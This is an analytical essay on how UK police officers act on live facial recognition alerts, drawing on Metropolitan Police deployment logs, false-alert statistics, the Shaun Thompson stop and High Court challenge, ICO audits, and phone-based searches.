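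The code of practice is the obvious place for rules on how sure officers must be, what happens when they disagree and what they must tell the person. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, had argued in the *BSCC Response to Home Office Consultation* that self-regulation and voluntary standards could not be relied on to protect human rights. He welcomed the government's plans in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked which safeguards would go into the law itself and which into the code. He had also seen that practice differed between forces at recent deployments, despite the national guidance.

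The government had not yet introduced the bill when Webster made that statement on 17 November 2026. Eight days later, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, including LFR (*New inquiry*, 2026). The Metropolitan Police was still using its 2024 policy that month. According to its website, the force was reviewing the policy and expected to publish an update by March 2026.

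## What officers do with alerts now

In an average week of 2026, the Met's cameras produced more alerts than the 42 the Essex team studied over eight months. According to the force's records, very few of the 2026 alerts were wrong. But no published study since the Essex one appears to have had independent researchers observe from inside the police van again, so the evidence of what officers do with an alert comes mainly from police counts, a court case, audits and campaigners watching from the pavement.

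### Far more alerts, far fewer mistakes

The Metropolitan Police log lists 240 deployments between January and August 2026, an average of 30 a month. There were 203 in the year to September 2025, about 17 a month (Jacques, 2025, *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*). The figures for arrests and false alerts in that year come from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025).

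| | London trial, six deployments | Year to September 2025 | January to August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deployments | 6 | 203 | 240 |
| Faces scanned | Roughly 34,000 | More than 3 million | About 4 million |
| Alerts | 42 | 2,077 | 2,372 |
| Alerts recorded as false | 14 | 10 | 13 |
| Arrests | 8 | 962 | 1,230 |
| Arrests per 100 alerts | 19 | 46 | 52 |

"False alert" means something slightly different in each column. The Essex team counted a match as incorrect only after an identity check. The Met's ten false alerts include four people whom officers never stopped, so somebody must have judged those matches incorrect by other means.

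In the trial, 64% of stops were mistakes, which is the trial figure that matters most for the public. The Met's log doesn't record stops, but the figures for the year to September 2025 put an upper limit on the share that were mistakes. Officers spoke to six people after false alerts that year. If the 962 arrests all followed alerts, officers stopped at least 968 people, so at most 0.6% of stops were mistakes. Even if the Met missed several false alerts for every one it recorded, the share would still be far below the trial's 64%.

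The error rate per face has also fallen greatly. In 2026 the Met recorded one false alert for about every 300,000 faces. The trial had one proven error for roughly every 2,400 faces, or one for every 1,000 if every unconfirmed alert counts as an error.

These rates are also better than the laboratory tests would predict. At a threshold of 0.6, the National Physical Laboratory found one false alert per 6,000 faces with a list of 10,000 images. Between January and early September 2024, when the Met mostly used that threshold with lists at least as long, it recorded one per 33,435 faces, according to Holgate and Farbey. Officers may have failed to record some false alerts, but probably not enough to explain the gap. If the true number had been five times higher, about a tenth of all alerts would have been false, and officers checking people's identities would have noticed. Poorer images on the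 street or changes to the software may explain the gap instead.

### Longer lists

Police now find many more wanted people per deployment than they did in the trials, mostly because the watchlists are longer. A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the public body that enforces equality law, analysed 130 Met deployments between September 2024 and May 2025 for the High Court case. The average watchlist had 15,537 images, and positive identifications averaged 0.06% of the number of people on the list, or about nine people per deployment.

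The same calculation for the six trial deployments also gives an average of 0.06%. Someone on a Met watchlist was no more likely to be found at a given deployment than in 2018 or 2019, although the cameras now scan more than twice as many faces each time. The comparison is rough, because there were only six trial deployments and the Met now lists people for a wider range of offences. Still, it suggests that the force makes more arrests because it looks for more people more often, not because it has become better at predicting where a particular person will be.

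Results can also be much worse than the Met's. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reported that the rail police spent £320,000 on a London trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces and led directly to no arrests. There was only one false match, but a low number of false alerts is little use if the cameras don't find anyone. At the Met's 2026 rates, half a million faces would have produced about 300 alerts and 150 arrests. The rail police may have been looking for fewer people, or for people who were less likely to pass the cameras.

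The Met's best-known success is in Croydon, where it fixed cameras to street furniture instead of using a van. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) reports more than 170 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. From January to March, the log lists 12 deployments on North End, Croydon's main shopping street, with 161 alerts, one of them false, and 89 arrests. Those deployments lasted just under 51 hours in total, so the Met made one arrest every 34 minutes, which supports the headline.

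The force also reported that crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same six months a year earlier. At one arrest every 35 minutes, 170 arrests would take about 100 hours, so the cameras were on for only a small part of the six months. They may have reduced crime by removing offenders or deterring others, but a comparison with the previous year cannot separate their effect from that of other changes.

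Live cameras have led to far fewer arrests in South Wales, where Peskett counted 93 by August 2025. Police there have reported no false alerts "for several years", according to Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit*, whereas operators accepted only 3% of alerts in the week of the Champions League final. The force's count of false alerts, like the Met's, depends on how officers classify an alert when nobody checks the person's identity.

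### What the logs leave out

Neither the Met's log nor Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) has a column for matches that operators rejected, and both leave out disagreements and early interventions. If street officers again made five stops of their own, as they did one afternoon in Romford, either log would show the deployment as a row of alerts and outcomes.

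The logs have a column for "unconfirmed" false alerts, which seems the natural place to record a match that an officer rejected on the screen without stopping the person. In the Met's log, this column is zero for all 240 deployments. Officers may not have rejected any matches this way in eight months, but the Met may instead record such rejections under "confirmed", as it apparently did with the four people nobody stopped in the previous year.

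The people officers did not stop are the best recent evidence of how well human review works. Between January and 10 October 2025, the Met recorded 12 false alerts, and officers approached eight of the people flagged (67%). In the trial, the share was about 47%, assuming every match that officers rejected was wrong.

So officers don't seem to have become better at catching the software's mistakes. They may even have become worse, but 12 cases are far too few to tell (the 95% confidence interval for the recent figure is about 39% to 86%), and the remaining false matches are probably closer lookalikes. People are much less likely to be stopped by mistake than during the trial, but the evidence suggests this is mainly because of better software and a higher threshold.

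Black people accounted for eight of the ten people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025, according to BBC News. If half of all the people scanned had been black, eight or more of the ten would be black by chance about one time in 18. If the true share was lower, chance is a less likely explanation. The make-up of the watchlist also matters, because a black passer-by is more likely to resemble someone on it if it includes more black people. The Met responds to concerns about bias by saying that independent tests show consistent performance across demographic groups. Ten cases are too few to overturn those tests, but they are a good reason to keep counting false alerts by ethnicity, which the public log does not include.

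Some of the recorded outcomes are also uncertain. In 2026 the Met listed 37 alerts as true but unconfirmed, perhaps because officers lost the person. If all 37 were wrong, about 2% of the year's alerts would have been false instead of 0.5%.

A much larger group of 862 alerts, 36% of the total, ended in "no action". The log does not define this term or separate the very different uses of discretion it could cover. In Richmond on 5 March, the Met recorded all three alerts as confirmed and took no action on any of them. Officers might have stopped those people and found that the courts had already dealt with them, as happened to the 15-year-old in Romford. They might also have found nothing wrong after a compliance check, or decided not to approach them.

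Greater Manchester's entries have the same problem. Six of them, from 19 December 2025 to 15 January 2026, record 42 alerts, none of them false. The alerts led to 14 arrests, 13 other outcomes and 14 cases of no action, with one alert unconfirmed. Only about a third of the alerts therefore led to an arrest, and officers must have made many decisions that the register does not explain.

The logs also leave out the time of each alert. At one camera position near the Notting Hill Carnival on 31 August 2026, the software issued 43 alerts in under eight and a half hours, an average of one every 12 minutes. During the trial, three alerts in four minutes overloaded the team in the van in Romford. The Met's eight deployments around the 2026 carnival produced 221 alerts and 129 arrests over two days, so its officers could evidently handle many alerts, but the logs don't show how carefully they judged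 them.

### When the match is right

Police now use some alerts to check on people who aren't wanted for anything. In July 2025, cameras in Lewisham picked out a registered sex offender whose court order banned him from using software to hide his browsing history. Officers found that he had been using a private browsing app, and he went to prison for 20 months. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found that three had breached their conditions.

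The Lewisham case is an almost pure example of bureaucratic suspicion. When the alert appeared, the officers had a court order and a facial recognition match, but no evidence of a new offence. The case is also one of the stronger arguments for such suspicion, because a court had imposed a specific restriction that police would struggle to enforce without checking.

Officers could stop any of the other 27 people at the carnival on a correct match and find nothing wrong. Depending on how officers filed them, such cases may explain many of the "no action" entries. They also make the false alert rate an incomplete measure of how often police stop people unnecessarily. Someone who has complied with every condition may set off a correct alert again at the next deployment.

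The Met said in October 2025 that its live cameras had led to more than 1,400 arrests, and that more than 1,000 of those people had been charged or cautioned. That is roughly seven in ten, which suggests that most of the arrests were well founded. Some of the remaining cases may still have been in progress. The figures do not show how many of these people the police would have found without the cameras.

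### Shaun Thompson at London Bridge

On 23 February 2024, police stopped Shaun Thompson near London Bridge after the Met's cameras flagged him. Thompson is a black Londoner who volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that patrols the streets to steer young people away from violence. The software had matched him to his brother, who was wanted on a court warrant for breaching bail after being accused of causing grievous bodily harm to Thompson.

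Holgate and Farbey recorded that the officers doubted that Thompson was the person on the watchlist. They questioned him anyway and made him prove who he was. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They ended the stop after looking at information about his brother on the Police National Computer, and a copy of his passport photograph on his phone confirmed his identity.

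South East Londoner, a local news site, reported that the officers held Thompson for 30 minutes and kept asking for fingerprints although he had shown them several identity documents. The judges mentioned only the passport photograph and did not say how long the stop lasted. They also gave the year as 2023 in one passage, apparently by mistake. But they treated the wrong match, the officers' doubts and the threat of arrest as facts, so these differences do not change the basic story.

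The officers suspected that the software was wrong, but expected the person in front of them to resolve the doubt. This behaviour is closer to the presumption to intervene that Fussey and Murray had described five years earlier than to simple deference to the software. Thompson said the experience left him angry, distressed and afraid that the cameras would pick him out again.

Thompson's fear is reasonable, since his brother may still be on the list. The officers might have released Thompson sooner if they had checked his brother's record earlier or asked Thompson whether any of his relatives looked like him.

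Thompson's stop took place under the Met's old policy and at a lower threshold than it uses now. The force has since said that officers spoke for less than five minutes to each of the six people stopped after false alerts in the year to September 2025. This doesn't contradict Thompson's account of his earlier stop, and it may mean that officers now let people go sooner. The force also said that nobody was arrested because of a false alert that year, but Thompson wasn't arrested either, only threatened with arrest.

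#### What the court decided

No court ruled on whether the officers had treated Thompson lawfully. In December 2024, the Met agreed to pay him a settlement, and the claimants withdrew their challenge to the policy in force when officers stopped him. He and Silkie Carlo continued with a challenge to the new policy.

The High Court heard that case on 27 and 28 January 2026 and dismissed it on 21 April, concluding that the policy limited officers' discretion clearly enough to be lawful. The court's *Press Summary* (2026) emphasised that it had not considered the merits of facial recognition as a policing tool. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) argued that the case was framed so narrowly that it left significant questions unanswered.

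One of these was how officers behave. Carlo had offered evidence of what she had seen at deployments, but the judges refused to admit it because it concerned how officers applied the policy, and the case was about the policy's terms. This was a sensible legal distinction given what the claimants had chosen to argue, but it means the judgment provides no reassurance about the practices that the Essex team had criticised.

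Big Brother Watch used its page *Facial recognition fight* to start raising money for an appeal. An appeal on the same grounds would again test whether the Met's rules are clear enough, so it would probably not settle how officers should have treated Thompson.

### What the auditors checked

The ICO began a series of audits of police facial recognition in 2025, starting with South Wales Police and Gwent Police. On 20 August, the ICO (2025) reported a "high level of assurance" that the two forces' procedures complied with data protection law. Trained staff reviewed the software's suggestions, no decision was solely automated, and officers had to apply formally before each deployment.

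The audit looked at training, how long the forces kept personal data and how they assessed risks. The ICO described it as a snapshot of two forces, not a detailed assessment of the technology. Computer Weekly noted that the published summary lacked detail.

An audit like this can show that a trained person looks at every match, but not how often that person is right. South Wales Police could have passed the same test in May 2017, when all its operators had taken a three-hour course. The Cardiff team learned much more by watching what happened in the vans afterwards.

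The ICO's findings were less favourable after more audits. By August 2026 it had audited five forces and found inconsistent compliance (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*). It made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part (Winson, *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*).

The average of more than 20 recommendations per force is a poor guide to how officers handle alerts, because the recommendations covered best practice as well as legal compliance and the audits were not only about live cameras. Leicestershire Police, for example, has used facial recognition to search stored images since 2015 but had never deployed it live when the ICO published its audit, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police pause*.

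### Watching from the pavement

Campaigners have provided most of the independent observation since 2020. Carlo, who has attended Met deployments for years, saw officers stop Thompson. In evidence that the High Court refused to admit, she also described several occasions when officers stopped people for covering their faces. She thought the latest was at London Bridge in February 2024. When she asked the officer why, he accepted that people could legally cover their faces but called it "suspicious activity" that justified trying to stop and question someone.

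If Carlo's account is right, at least one officer was still treating avoidance as a reason for suspicion five years after Romford, despite the ethics panel's advice. Carlo opposes the technology, and the judges considered that she had acted as an advocate in much of her evidence. This is a good reason to discount her opinions about how common such stops are, but a weaker reason to doubt her report of a specific conversation with an officer.

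Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly who wants the police to stop using live facial recognition, tracked the Met's deployments since 2020 in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026). Deployment records can show where and how often the force uses its cameras, but not what an officer thought when an alert appeared.

Campaigners watching from the pavement have the opposite problem. They can see officers surround a person, hear some of the conversation and speak to the person afterwards, but they can't see the two faces on the screen, the matches that officers reject or the messages officers send each other. They are also much more likely to notice a bad stop than an alert that officers sensibly ignored. The Essex team could watch from both positions, so its small study is still more informative about officers' decisions than thousands of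 entries in the Met's log.

Essex Police, which used software from Corsight, paused its deployments, and Biometric Update reported on evaluations of Corsight's system in March 2026. Such tests can show whom the software misses and whether its results differ between groups. Fieldwork is still needed to show how officers respond, since the same alert could lead one officer to ask a polite question and five others to surround a schoolboy.

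### Searching by phone

Police can also photograph someone with a mobile device and compare the picture with a database, a method they call operator-initiated facial recognition. South Wales Police and Gwent Police were piloting it when the ICO audited them in 2025, and the Met has announced a six-month test.

Suspicion usually begins with the alert when police use a live camera, but an officer using a phone chooses someone to photograph before there can be a match. The Metropolitan Police describes the phone tool as one for officers who "decide they need to take an image".

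When officers photograph people themselves, the process is in one way closer to traditional policing than live scanning is, because the officer needs some reason to be interested in the person first. It also spares everyone else on the street from a scan. But it gives individual officers more control over whose face the software checks. If they tend to suspect young black men more readily than others, they will photograph more of them, and even perfectly accurate software would not correct that. A live camera at least scans everybody who walks past, although the police still choose the location and the watchlist.

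In Romford in 2019, officers photographed two people who had tried to hide their faces, and only one matched the watchlist. Arrest figures for such searches would include only that person. A fair count would also include everyone officers photographed without finding a match, and the reason officers chose them.

The database can also be far larger than a watchlist, which makes chance resemblances more likely. If false matches rose in proportion to the number of images, a search of one million images would wrongly match about one person in 60, based on the National Physical Laboratory's results. The real rate could be quite different because it depends on the software, the threshold and the quality of the photograph. But officers can't assume that the Met's very low false alert rate for live cameras applies to searches on their phones.

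The phone could shorten some encounters by identifying a person who has no documents or has given a false name. It would be less helpful to someone in Thompson's position. The live camera had matched him to his brother's watchlist entry, and a photograph taken on the phone might also match him to a police picture of his brother. An officer could then mistake the second match for independent confirmation of the first.
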